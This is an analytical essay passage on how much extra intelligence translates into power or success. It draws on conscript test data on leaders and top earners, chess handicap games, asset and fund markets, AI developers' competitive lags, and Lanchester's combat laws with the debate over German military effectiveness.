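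In Finland, parties choose the candidates, but voters pick an individual, often from dozens of names. Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues found in *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* that local candidates who lost scored higher than the general male population, and those who won scored higher still. Local politicians were about as able as men with university degrees. Members of parliament had slightly higher cognitive scores than local politicians and considerably higher noncognitive scores.

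Jokela and colleagues found that motivation to lead and a sense of duty were the strongest personality predictors of becoming a candidate. Among the cognitive tests, arithmetic was the most useful predictor. Among men who were otherwise alike, those who did better on visual puzzles, the part closest to a standard IQ test, were slightly less likely to run and to be elected.

They then used close elections to estimate what difference such people make in office. When candidates of the same party are almost tied, luck largely decides which of them gets the seat. Councils that gained more members with high leadership motivation later had healthier finances. The estimates for cognitive ability were in the same direction but not statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether cleverer councillors govern better.

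### Do scores level off among top earners?

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, reported that among 59,000 Swedish men, average cognitive ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it stayed flat at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. Linköping University (2023) notes that differences in prestige between jobs such as doctor, judge and member of parliament were also unrelated to ability.

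Keuschnigg and colleagues had predicted a plateau because they thought family advantages and early luck would matter most at the top. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* uses a model by Denrell and Liu to explain how luck could produce one. In the model, people with different levels of skill make repeated attempts at something, and each success makes the next one more likely. The most skilled people succeed most of the time anyway, so a lucky start adds little. People of moderate skill are much more common, and a few of them get lucky early and keep succeeding as a result. These few can outnumber the most skilled people at the very top, which lowers the average skill there.

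Skill never stops helping in this model. A plateau in leaders' scores could therefore appear even if greater intelligence always improved a person's chances.

It is also unclear how general the plateau is. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish records and found no plateau. The Finnish and Swedish curves were very similar for the bottom 90% of earners, but above that, Finnish scores began to rise faster. Of the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had scored in the highest band of the cognitive test, whereas in Sweden the share in that band fell steeply among the top 3%.

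The two datasets differ in several ways:

| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Men with test scores and 11 years of earnings | 59,387 | About 336,000 |
| Native-born men tested | 94% | 80% |
| Time of the test | Before service | First weeks of service |
| Parts of the cognitive test | Four | Three |
| Income counted | Wages | Wages and business income |

None of these differences obviously explains the disagreement, because a difference that did would have to affect only the top tenth of earners. The Finnish test missed men who did not serve, but it covered more than 85% of the top tenth. Leaving out business income barely changed Terviö's results. The Finnish records replace the highest wages each year with a single typical value for the top 1%, which would tend to hide a rise at the top, so the true Finnish curve may be even steeper.

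Terviö calls the difference a mystery, but suggests that some future high earners in Sweden may not have tried hard on the test, or that top earners in the two countries may take different amounts of their income as capital gains. The way Keuschnigg and colleagues selected their sample is another possible explanation. They began with 670,203 men who entered the job market between 1991 and 2003 and kept fewer than a tenth, according to their description as quoted on the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023). If their criteria removed able high earners more often than other men, they could have created a plateau. Chance is a less likely explanation, because even the top 1% contained about 590 men, enough to estimate their average score to within a fraction of a point.

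Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), ability rose most steeply with earnings among the highest earners in both countries. The top 1% scored about one standard deviation above median earners. These results make the Swedish plateau look like an exception, but they don't explain it.

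Other Swedish evidence gives reasons for doubt. Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' traits rose almost linearly with their pay. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review, describes Swedish research that grouped men by test score instead of by income. In that research, earnings rose fastest with ability among the lowest scorers, and at about the same rate in each of the other groups.

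Part of the steepening in Finland and Norway comes from ranking earners by percentile, so it does not prove that intelligence brings increasing returns. On a bell curve, the distance from the 98th to the 99th percentile is about eleven times the distance from the 50th to the 51st, so even a straight-line relationship would look steeper near the top.

### What leaders' scores say about the value of intelligence

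Barak and Edelman argue that leadership rewards intelligence only weakly, since executives and politicians score less than one standard deviation above average. If quick information processing were the key to leading companies and countries, they reason, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. This is part of their case that AI will have less of an edge as a chief executive than as an engineer.

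The data could not have shown leaders three standard deviations above average, because the highest band includes everyone more than about 1.75 above. A group of only geniuses would average 9 on this scale, which converts to two standard deviations above average in the table. The leaders are well short of that, so the objection doesn't settle the matter.

A more serious problem is that the inference treats moderate scores as evidence of saturation. Suppose intelligence and success both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. Let I and S be a person's intelligence and success, in standard deviations from the average:

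S = 0.3 × I + everything else

"Everything else" includes charm, family, ambition and luck, which in this example are unrelated to intelligence. Each extra standard deviation of intelligence adds 0.3 standard deviations of success on average, however intelligent the person already is.

To find the average intelligence of successful people, one has to run the calculation the other way:

Average I = 0.3 × S

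People three standard deviations above average in success are therefore, on average, only 0.9 standard deviations above average in intelligence. That figure would be three only if the correlation were 1, meaning that nothing except intelligence affected success.

High intelligence would still be a large advantage in this example. A man three standard deviations above average in intelligence would have about a 1.4% chance of being at least three above average in success, 17 times the chance of a man of average intelligence. But such men are so rare that they would hold fewer than 2% of the top positions. Most of those positions would go to the far larger number of moderately intelligent people who were unusually strong or lucky in other ways.

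These invented numbers are close to the real ones. The top 0.1% in income begins about 3.1 standard deviations above average, so the example would put people at that level 0.93 standard deviations above average in intelligence, or in the top 18%. Adams and colleagues found that the median large-company executive was in the top 17%. Leaders' scores are therefore what one would expect without any saturation, though this doesn't prove that the relationship is a straight line.

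In the example, scores vary as much among the successful as among everyone else, but in the real data they vary less among the successful. In Finland, the middle half of men's scores spanned about 1.5 standard deviations among the lower half of earners but only 0.9 among top earners. Bratsberg and his colleagues likewise found that almost no top earners had the lowest scores, while some high scorers earned very little. So low ability seems to keep people out of top jobs more reliably than high ability gets them in.

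It is easier to test whether the benefits of intelligence level off by comparing the success of people at different levels of intelligence than by measuring the intelligence of successful people. Terviö also made this comparison and found that Finnish men's average earnings rose with their test scores all the way to the top 1% of scores. If extra intelligence stops raising earnings at some point, that point seems to be higher still.

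Barak and Edelman have better support for their claim that intelligence contributes little to success in leadership compared with everything else. A correlation of 0.3 means that intelligence accounts for only 9% of the variation in success. They may also be right that intelligence matters more in technical work. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7% of men with the highest scores on visual puzzles became inventors with patents, compared with less than 1% of men below the median. That difference is much larger than the one between leaders and the general population, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

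Earnings are also an imperfect measure of power. A mayor earns about as much as a doctor but can close a school. Parents who help their sons do well on tests may also help them find good jobs, which could explain some of the correlation between scores and careers.

We cannot tell from the conscript records what intelligence beyond the human range would bring. A correlation depends partly on how much people differ. If everyone were the same height, height would have no correlation with success at basketball, but a player twice as tall would still have an enormous advantage. Human differences in intelligence may be too small to reveal what a superintelligence could do. But the returns to intelligence could also flatten just above the human range, as they might where the future is unpredictable. Extending the straight line in the example to someone 20 standard deviations above average would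 therefore be a guess.

The records also do not measure the intelligence of a whole organization. Leaders can hire people cleverer than themselves, as when a chief executive who scores 6.7 employs economists who average 7. The company might then be very good at gathering information and reasoning even though its leader's score was moderate. Replacing the chief executive would change only a small part of that ability, which may be one reason doing so had such a modest effect on Hungarian firms.

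## How rivals limit what the smarter side can win

Even when an organization makes a good decision and carries it out, rivals can limit what it gains. They may be able to play so safely that nobody can beat them, or they may bid up the price of whatever the smarter side wants to buy. If the decision succeeds anyway, they can copy it.

### Contests with a ceiling

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails in secret. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin will lose only half the time on average, however clever the opponent is. If the opponent picks heads with probability q, the chance of a match is:

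½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

The answer is the same for every q, so the opponent gains nothing by thinking harder. John von Neumann proved a general version of this in 1928. In any two-player game with a finite number of strategies, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy, often a randomized one, that guarantees at least a certain average result against every opponent.

People are easier to beat when they choose for themselves than when they toss a coin. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that looked for patterns in its opponents' choices, and it won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds. Its opponents could have reduced its win rate to 50% by tossing a coin. A smarter player can gain an advantage in this game only through the other side's mistakes or by cheating, for instance by glimpsing the coin.

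Von Neumann's theorem covers chess too, and most experts think the guaranteed result is a draw. But chess has far too many positions for anyone to work out the strategy that guarantees it, so the better player usually wins. One way to measure a gap in skill is to take pieces away from the stronger player until the two are evenly matched. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes being smarter at chess as being able to win with fewer resources.

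In Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela, an open-source chess program far stronger than any human, played 31 games without one of its rooks against strong amateurs and a few masters. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played much faster and often faced several of them at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The players who beat it had to play almost perfectly, with accuracy scores of at least 97% according to another chess engine.

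Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs Leela's handicap games, estimates that in slow games Leela playing without a rook would be an even match for a player rated about 2400. Playing without a knight, which is worth less than a rook, Leela would be an even match for a player rated about 2600. The difference in value between the two pieces therefore offsets a rating gap of roughly 200 points, at which the weaker player normally scores about 24%. These are one expert's estimates from a small number of games.

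Grandmasters do much better against Leela when they have more time. In three-minute games, Leela started without a rook against grandmasters in the world's top 50 and won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Kaufman thinks the slower pace improves human play by about 600 rating points. The grandmaster Awonder Liang, who had an extra knight, lost six and drew four of his ten three-minute games, but won one and drew three of his other games, according to Leela Chess Zero (2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that, of the grandmasters who tried fast games in which Leela started without its queen and they started without a knight, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

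All these results depend on human mistakes. A player who starts without a rook should lose, and Leela would lose such a game to another top engine. It beats people by keeping the position complicated until they make a mistake.

More intelligence brings large gains against weak opponents but hardly any against those who are already close to perfect. Top chess engines, for example, rarely make mistakes. When Stockfish beat Leela by 53.5 to 46.5 in a 100-game match, it won 23 games and lost 16, according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*, so the other 61 were draws. Draws are common because a small advantage, such as one extra pawn, is often not enough to force checkmate. An engine that starts from a balanced position loses only if its errors add up to a larger advantage for its opponent.

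A limit on how much the smarter side can win in a game may not apply in business or politics. Nobody knows how close people come to perfection in those contests. They also have no fixed set of moves, and a smarter side can look for ones that its rivals did not know were possible.

### Paying for what you know

An investor who discovers that a share is too cheap will buy it, which raises the price. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* explains that trading on knowledge uses up its value, because the price comes to reflect what the trader knew. An amateur who buys Nintendo shares because Super Mario is popular is too late to profit from that fact.

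The management scholar Jay Barney applied similar reasoning to firms in *Strategic Factor Markets* (1986). A strategic factor market is any market where firms buy what they need to carry out a strategy, such as land, patents or other companies. Suppose a hotel chain realizes that a quiet town will become a popular resort, which makes a site there worth $100 million. If rivals realize this too, they will bid the price up to about $100 million, and the landowner will get nearly all the gain. If rivals think the site is worth only $60 million, the chain can buy it for slightly more than that and gain almost $40 million.

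The chain's profit depends on how much better its estimate is than the next bidder's. If every chain became equally good at forecasting, the landowner would benefit. Barney concluded that, unless they are lucky, firms can expect unusual profits from such purchases only if they know something others don't. He advised them to study their own skills and assets more than the market, because rivals can study the market just as well. The site might be worth $120 million to a chain that already owned the town's only ferry, and that chain could profitably outbid everyone even if all the bidders knew the same facts.

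Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool objected to Barney in 1989 that some valuable assets are not for sale. A firm has to build a reputation or the loyalty of its dealers over many years, so competitors cannot bid up the price of either.

Investment funds offer a cleaner test because their results are easy to measure. Investors put more money into funds that have done well, but those funds do not reliably go on beating the market. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), the economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green showed that this pattern could occur even if some managers were highly skilled, so it does not prove that the successful ones were just lucky.

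In their model, a fund's advantage shrinks as it grows, because good ideas run out and large trades move prices. Suppose a manager can beat the market by 5% a year before costs, costs rise by one percentage point for every billion dollars in the fund, and the fee is 1%. If the fund holds q billion dollars, its investors beat the market by:

5 − q − 1 percent

Investors keep adding money to a fund until their returns no longer beat the market. A manager with a 5% edge attracts money until the fund reaches $4 billion, and one with a 10% edge until it reaches $9 billion. Investors in both funds then earn the same as the market, although one manager is twice as good. The better manager collects $90 million a year in fees, and the other collects $40 million.

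Both managers would earn more by keeping their funds smaller and charging higher fees:

| | 5% edge | 10% edge |
|---|---|---|
| Fund size with a 1% fee | $4 billion | $9 billion |
| Yearly fees | $40 million | $90 million |
| Most profitable size | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Most the manager can earn in a year | $62.5 million | $250 million |
| Investors' gain over the market | None | None |

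At the most profitable size, doubling the edge quadruples the manager's income. The conversion elasticity is 2 for the manager and zero for the investors, so anyone who looked only at investors' returns would wrongly conclude that skill was worthless. In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), Berk and Jules van Binsbergen later found that the average mutual fund gained about $3.2 million a year from trading and that differences between managers lasted up to ten years.

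The best-known fund to stay small is Medallion, which belongs to Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. From 1988 to 2018 it averaged returns of 66% a year before fees and 39% after them, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). The fees eventually rose to 5% of the money invested plus 44% of profits. Renaissance closed Medallion to outsiders, so most of the money in it belongs to employees. The firm pays out profits to keep the fund at around $10 billion.

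Superior reasoning made the people at Renaissance extremely rich, but it did not let them take over the stock market. If Medallion could have kept reinvesting at that 39%, $10 billion would have become about $7 trillion in 20 years. Renaissance evidently did not expect its advantage to survive that much growth. Its funds for outside investors use different strategies and have done much worse. In 2020 they lost money while Medallion reportedly gained 76%.

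### How quickly AI developers catch up

Renaissance keeps its methods secret, but AI companies sell access to their models, and rivals can study what those models do. Employees also change jobs and take ideas with them. How far rivals lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

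*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and counted the days since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. How far open-weight models lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months.

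| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (US), December 2026 | 175 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight model on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models behind American ones, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Epoch AI |

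Companies with closed models are also close to one another. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on Epoch AI's index (*Our latest work*). *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that developers improve most in the areas where they are behind, and that a growing number of models are close to the top. In the paper's theory, this can happen when leaders face diminishing returns and followers can catch up quickly. But developers kept advantages in particular areas, so catching up did not make the models interchangeable.

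Customers also switch models quickly. Data from Vercel, which routes requests to AI models, suggest that a model has a half-life of about six weeks (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models*). Some of those customers are presumably switching to a newer model from the same developer, which would not weaken that developer's position.

A model's abilities also become cheap soon after they appear. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) summarizes Epoch's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate of decline is 75-fold a year at first and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

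Customers' bills aren't necessarily falling that fast. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved in a year, and that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Newer models reason at greater length, which cancels out the lower price per word.

A company can still earn a lot from a lead of a few months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year, even though open-weight models could already do many of the same coding tasks. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models are less of a threat than they seem because the leaders' costs keep falling too.

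A lag in months can also understate a lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's level from how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. In its model, the follower does its own research and also absorbs a fixed fraction of the gap each month. If both sides' own research proceeds at a steady pace, the gap settles at:

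Gap = (leader's speed − follower's own speed) / fraction absorbed each month

A leader's advantage in ability can grow much faster than the follower's lag in months. By Epoch's figures, the gap is 8 index points, or four months, so the leader improves by about 2 points a month. Suppose the follower gains 1 point a month from its own research, a figure invented for this example. To keep the gap at 8 points, it must also close an eighth of the gap each month by copying the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need about five and a half months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as the gap shrank. If the leader instead doubled its speed, while the follower's own research and the share of the gap it copied each month stayed the same, the gap would eventually triple to 24 points. The lag would grow only from four months to six, but the follower would then need 11 months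 to catch up if the leader stopped.

### When an early lead grows

Rivals imitate more slowly when they cannot see what they need to copy. OpenAI staff used GPT-6 Astra before its release, and Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding product, called it "probably our biggest competitive advantage" during that time. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes his claim that it let OpenAI bring some of its plans forward by six months. Sottiaux has an interest in promoting the model, but comparisons of public models would not show this kind of lead. The lead could also grow if a company uses each private model to build the next one sooner than its rivals can.

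Compute gives leaders some protection even when their ideas spread. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the best models, training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Some developers' methods got much more from the same compute, but these mattered mainly for smaller models. Mertens and colleagues think no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. A leader could get that access by spending its revenue on chips, then use them to train better models that bring in more revenue.

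Economists say a process has increasing returns when getting ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. Network effects are a common cause. A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, and a marketplace with many sellers attracts buyers, who attract more sellers.

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled competition between technologies that become more valuable as more people use them in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Suppose half of all customers prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each customer values their preferred technology at $10 and the other at $8, and each technology is worth 10 cents more for every person already using it. At first people choose what they like. But once A leads by more than 20 users, even those who prefer B will choose A, and its lead will grow without limit. If customers arrive in random order,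 one technology will eventually take over, and chance determines which one.

Increasing returns can make a small advantage in intelligence decisive, but they can do the same for a lucky start, and they can protect a mediocre leader from a smarter newcomer. It is uncertain how often an inferior product wins this way, because *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputes the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard. AI models seem to have weaker network effects than telephones, since a person can get good answers from a chatbot that few others use. Raman and colleagues found that usage was spreading across more developers, whereas Arthur's model would predict the opposite for one dominant technology.

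Learning from use can also make a lead grow. In many industries, unit costs fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. At 20% per doubling, a firm that has made eight times as much as its rival has doubled its production three more times, so its unit costs are about half its rival's (0.8³ = 0.51). It can then charge less, sell more and learn faster.

In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured how much memory-chip makers learned from experience. Costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. Firms learned three times as much from making a chip themselves as from a rival making one, but they still learned from rivals' production, including production in other countries. In five of the seven generations of chips studied, experience with the previous generation did little to help firms,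 so a firm that had led in that generation had to start learning again.

AI companies may learn more from one generation to the next, because their models help build their successors. If that advantage were growing faster than rivals could copy it, the rivals should be falling further behind. Epoch's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, but the estimates are too rough for a one-month change to mean much. They also leave out unreleased models, where a growing lead would appear first.

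## Skill against numbers in war

A smarter company can spend years winning customers from a larger rival, but an army may have only days before a larger enemy destroys it, so it matters how many extra enemy soldiers better skill can offset. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two answers, which apply to different ways of fighting.

### Lanchester's two laws

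Suppose a red force and a green force can see each other and aim. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting and how effective each of them is. If R and G are the numbers of soldiers, and each red soldier destroys r enemies per hour and each green soldier g:

dR/dt = −g × G and dG/dt = −r × R

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that r × R² − g × G² stays constant throughout the battle. The side that starts with the larger term wins. Under this square law, a side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more people.

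In an example from *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005), 200 red soldiers fight 100 green soldiers who are each three times as effective. The reds' strength is 200², or 40,000, and the greens' is 3 × 100², or 30,000. The reds win, and 100 of them survive.

The linear law applies where extra soldiers bring only one of these benefits. In hand-to-hand fighting on a narrow front, those at the back cannot reach the enemy. If gunners know only roughly where the enemy is and shell the whole area, a larger force fires more shells but also gives the other side more to hit. Each side's strength is then its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, and the greens in MacKay's example would win by 300 to 200.

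| Enemy's advantage in numbers | Effectiveness needed to match it, linear law | Effectiveness needed to match it, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 to 1 | 1.22 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 to 1 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 to 1 | 3 times | 9 times |

If power means the size of the enemy a force can match, it rises in proportion to the force's effectiveness under Lanchester's linear law (an elasticity of 1), but only with the square root of effectiveness under his square law (an elasticity of 0.5).

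A commander can improve these odds without making any soldier a better shot. If the greens fight 100 reds and then the other 100, they beat both groups and have about 58 soldiers left. Splitting the enemy into two equal groups cuts its strength in half, which helps the greens as much as doubling their own effectiveness. An outnumbered force can also hide. MacKay suggests spreading tanks along the edge of a wood, so that the enemy has to fire blindly while the tanks can aim. Both methods depend on how well the whole force observes and coordinates, so they are closer to organizational intelligence than marksmanship is.

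### How well the laws fit real battles

The square law's best result comes from the 1945 battle between American and Japanese forces on Iwo Jima. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a re-analysis in which the square law accounted for 99% of the variation in the data. But the linear law accounted for 90%, and the daily records cover only American troop numbers, so the battle is a weak test of which law is right.

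Historians have daily figures for both sides at Kursk, where German and Soviet armies fought in July 1943, and in the Ardennes, where Germany attacked the Western Allies in December 1944. The laws do much worse on these battles. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) concluded that neither law fitted. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on land battles, none of which established the square law. The institute has its own combat model, but independent researchers carried out eight of the nine tests.

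One reason for the poor fit is that large battles consist of many smaller fights. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) describes a study that divided Kursk into four phases, according to whether the Germans were attacking strong defences, attacking weaker ones, defending or withdrawing. The laws then accounted for about 80% of the variation in losses, but using the average losses in each phase did equally well, so knowing the numbers of soldiers added almost nothing.

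Pincombe and colleagues found that each side's losses at Kursk followed its own numbers more closely than the enemy's. Commanders may have sent more troops where they expected harder fighting, but the researchers doubt that this explains the whole pattern. The amount of ammunition German soldiers fired each day predicted Soviet losses well. For most of the battle, however, it was unrelated to the number of German soldiers present, whereas Lanchester's equations treat every soldier as a shooter.

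MacKay also reports that the researcher Dean Hartley estimated the exponent on numbers from a wide range of battles and got 0.7, compared with 1 in the linear law and 2 in the square law. At that value, a force outnumbered two to one would need only about 1.6 times its opponent's effectiveness to be evenly matched. Lanchester's laws explain why numbers or skill might dominate, but the best exponent varies so much between battles that MacKay thinks such formulas are of little use for predicting any one of them.

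### Were German soldiers better?

Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, tried to measure skill from the results of battles. His Quantified Judgment Model compares two sides' combat power, P, as follows:

P₁ / P₂ = (S₁ × F₁) / (S₂ × F₂) × CEV

S is the strength of each side's troops and weapons, and F covers circumstances such as terrain, weather and fortifications. CEV, the combat effectiveness value, is the ratio of the two sides' quality. Dupuy used records to estimate the other terms, including the power ratio that would explain the result, and then solved for CEV.

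From 81 engagements in 1943 and 1944, Dupuy estimated that German ground forces were 20% to 30% more effective than their American and British opponents. Lawrence, in *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army*, quotes him as writing that, man for man, German soldiers inflicted casualties at about a 50% higher rate than they suffered them, whether they were attacking or defending, and whether they won or lost.

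Under the square law, a 50% advantage in effectiveness offsets numerical odds of only 1.22 to 1, because the square root of 1.5 is 1.22. This fits Dupuy's other estimate of a 20% to 30% advantage in effectiveness, which in his formula is worth the same as having a force 20% to 30% stronger.

The Allies had a larger advantage than that. A reader comment below Lawrence's article quotes Dupuy's totals of 1.78 million Western troops against 940,000 Germans, or 1.9 to 1, with about 48,000 casualties on each side. Equal losses at those odds would suggest each German was almost 1.9 times as effective as each Western soldier. Dupuy's own scores, which allow for the benefit of fighting from defensive positions, give a ratio of 1.55.

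In *Fighting Power* (1982), the Israeli historian Martin van Creveld started from Dupuy's results and looked for their cause in how the German and American armies were organized. The German army trained soldiers thoroughly and kept them together in small, close-knit units. Commanders told junior leaders what to achieve and let them decide how, so decisions did not have to wait for reports to go up the hierarchy and orders to come back. Van Creveld thought the American army was run like a large industrial company, with central planning and interchangeable workers. He most criticized its practice of sending replacements one by one to units where they knew nobody.

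### The dispute over Dupuy's figures

CEV is whatever remains after the model has accounted for everything else, so any mistake about weapons or terrain turns into apparent skill. It also includes morale and exhaustion. Hartley, Posen and colleagues (1991), in *Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness*, applied Dupuy's model to 56 battles for a Pentagon office. Values above 1 favor Germany:

| Germany's opponent | First World War | Second World War |
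|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.49 | 1.23 |
| United Kingdom | 1.22 | 1.54 |
| Russia or Soviet Union | 3.15 | 2.85 |

Germany's low score against the United States in the First World War comes from battles in 1918, when fresh American troops met Germans who had just failed to win the war with a huge offensive. Each average covers only nine or ten battles.

The battle records were unreliable. Dupuy's organization compiled a large database of battles for the US Army. In 1984, army historians checked 159 entries from eight of the battles and judged 67% wrong and another 18% questionable. The army later had the database revised, but six of the 33 entries that Biddle and Long checked for *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* were still off by at least 20%. They also removed duplicate battles and could not find out how the compilers had chosen which battles to include.

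Several American officers who were also historians disputed the conclusion. Mansoor (2006), in *The GI Offensive in Europe*, summarizes their case and adds his own. In the Vosges mountains of eastern France, from October 1944 to January 1945, the US Seventh Army beat a larger German force that had the advantage of defending rough country in bad weather. Mansoor also defends the system of sending individual soldiers as replacements. The United States raised only 89 army divisions for the whole war, too few to pull divisions out of the line regularly, so individual replacements were the only way to keep them at strength.

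Christopher Lawrence, who runs the Dupuy Institute, acknowledges in its *Response 2 (Performance of Armies)* (2018) that people had to accept Dupuy's model to accept his results. In *War by Numbers* (2017) he therefore compared losses in dozens of division-sized engagements without using the model, and still found a German advantage. He complains that the critics never collected comparable data. The Vosges campaign shows that the advantage was not universal, but one campaign cannot disprove an average advantage. German units probably had an edge in many battles in 1943 and 1944, though its size is uncertain. Lawrence adds that nobody has properly measured how the edge changed over time, and that late in the war it is hard to separate Allied improvement from German decline.

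### Why Germany still lost

Germany fought several large enemies at once. By early 1945 it had more than 200 divisions facing the Soviet Union and the equivalent of 26 in the west, according to *Eisenhower as Supreme Allied Commander*. The Allies had 13,000 aircraft in Europe, while Germany had fewer than 2,000 serviceable ones. Even a German combat effectiveness value (CEV) of 2.85 on the Eastern Front would not have made up for being outnumbered everywhere, and heavy losses among junior leaders made German forces less skilled.

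Mansoor argues that numbers alone don't explain the Allied victory, because American commanders in Europe seldom had overwhelming superiority on the ground. He thinks the German army fought well at close quarters but was poor at logistics, intelligence, artillery support, cooperation between services and adapting to new Allied methods. The Allies were better at these things, and codebreaking let them read many German messages. An organization can therefore be highly intelligent at one level and foolish at another. Well-trained German battalions could not make up for Hitler's decision to fight the Soviet Union and the United States while Britain was still undefeated.

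### Biddle's theory of force employment

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their forces decides battles more than numbers or technology do. He thought researchers had not proved any of the three explanations (force use, numbers or technology), according to The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016).

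Biddle uses the term "modern system" for the most effective way of fighting. Armies developed it during the First World War to survive machine guns and heavy artillery. Attackers move in small groups from one piece of cover to the next, while others fire to keep the defenders' heads down. Infantry, tanks and artillery support each other. Defenders hide, spread out over a deep area instead of one line, and keep reserves to send where the enemy breaks in. In Lanchester's terms, this makes the enemy's aimed fire more like blind fire. The system is difficult to use because dozens of small groups have to make sensible decisions out of sight of their commanders.

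He tested the theory on battles where its predictions differed from those of rival theories. In March 1918, the Germans had only slightly more divisions than the Allies on the Western Front and almost no tanks, but using these methods they advanced about 40 miles through lines that had hardly moved in three years. In July 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans near Caen. In Operation Goodwood, they sent three armored divisions with too little infantry against a deep German defense. The attack stopped after about seven miles, and they lost several hundred tanks.

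The third case was the Gulf War of 1991, in which fewer than one in 3,000 of the American-led coalition's troops died in combat. Many people credited American technology. Biddle studied 73 Easting, a desert battle where an American troop with nine tanks in the lead destroyed 28 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes without losing any of its own. The Iraqis had piled sand in front of their vehicles, which revealed their positions and could not stop a shell. They had also posted no lookouts far enough forward to warn them.

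Researchers reran this battle with changes in a detailed computer reconstruction. American losses stayed as low as in the real battle only when the Americans had their advanced equipment and the Iraqis made their mistakes. Better sights and guns are deadly to a tank in plain view but do much less to one that is properly dug in. Biddle concluded that advanced technology does the most damage to unskilled armies, so the gap between skilled and unskilled armies should widen as weapons improve. The value of numbers also depends on skill, because an army that cannot use cover gives the enemy more targets when it sends more soldiers.

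Skill is therefore partly a complement to numbers and weapons, and an army that has plenty of both may gain a great deal from using them better. But a simulation depends on its programmers' assumptions, and the desert gave American gunners an unusually clear view through their sights.

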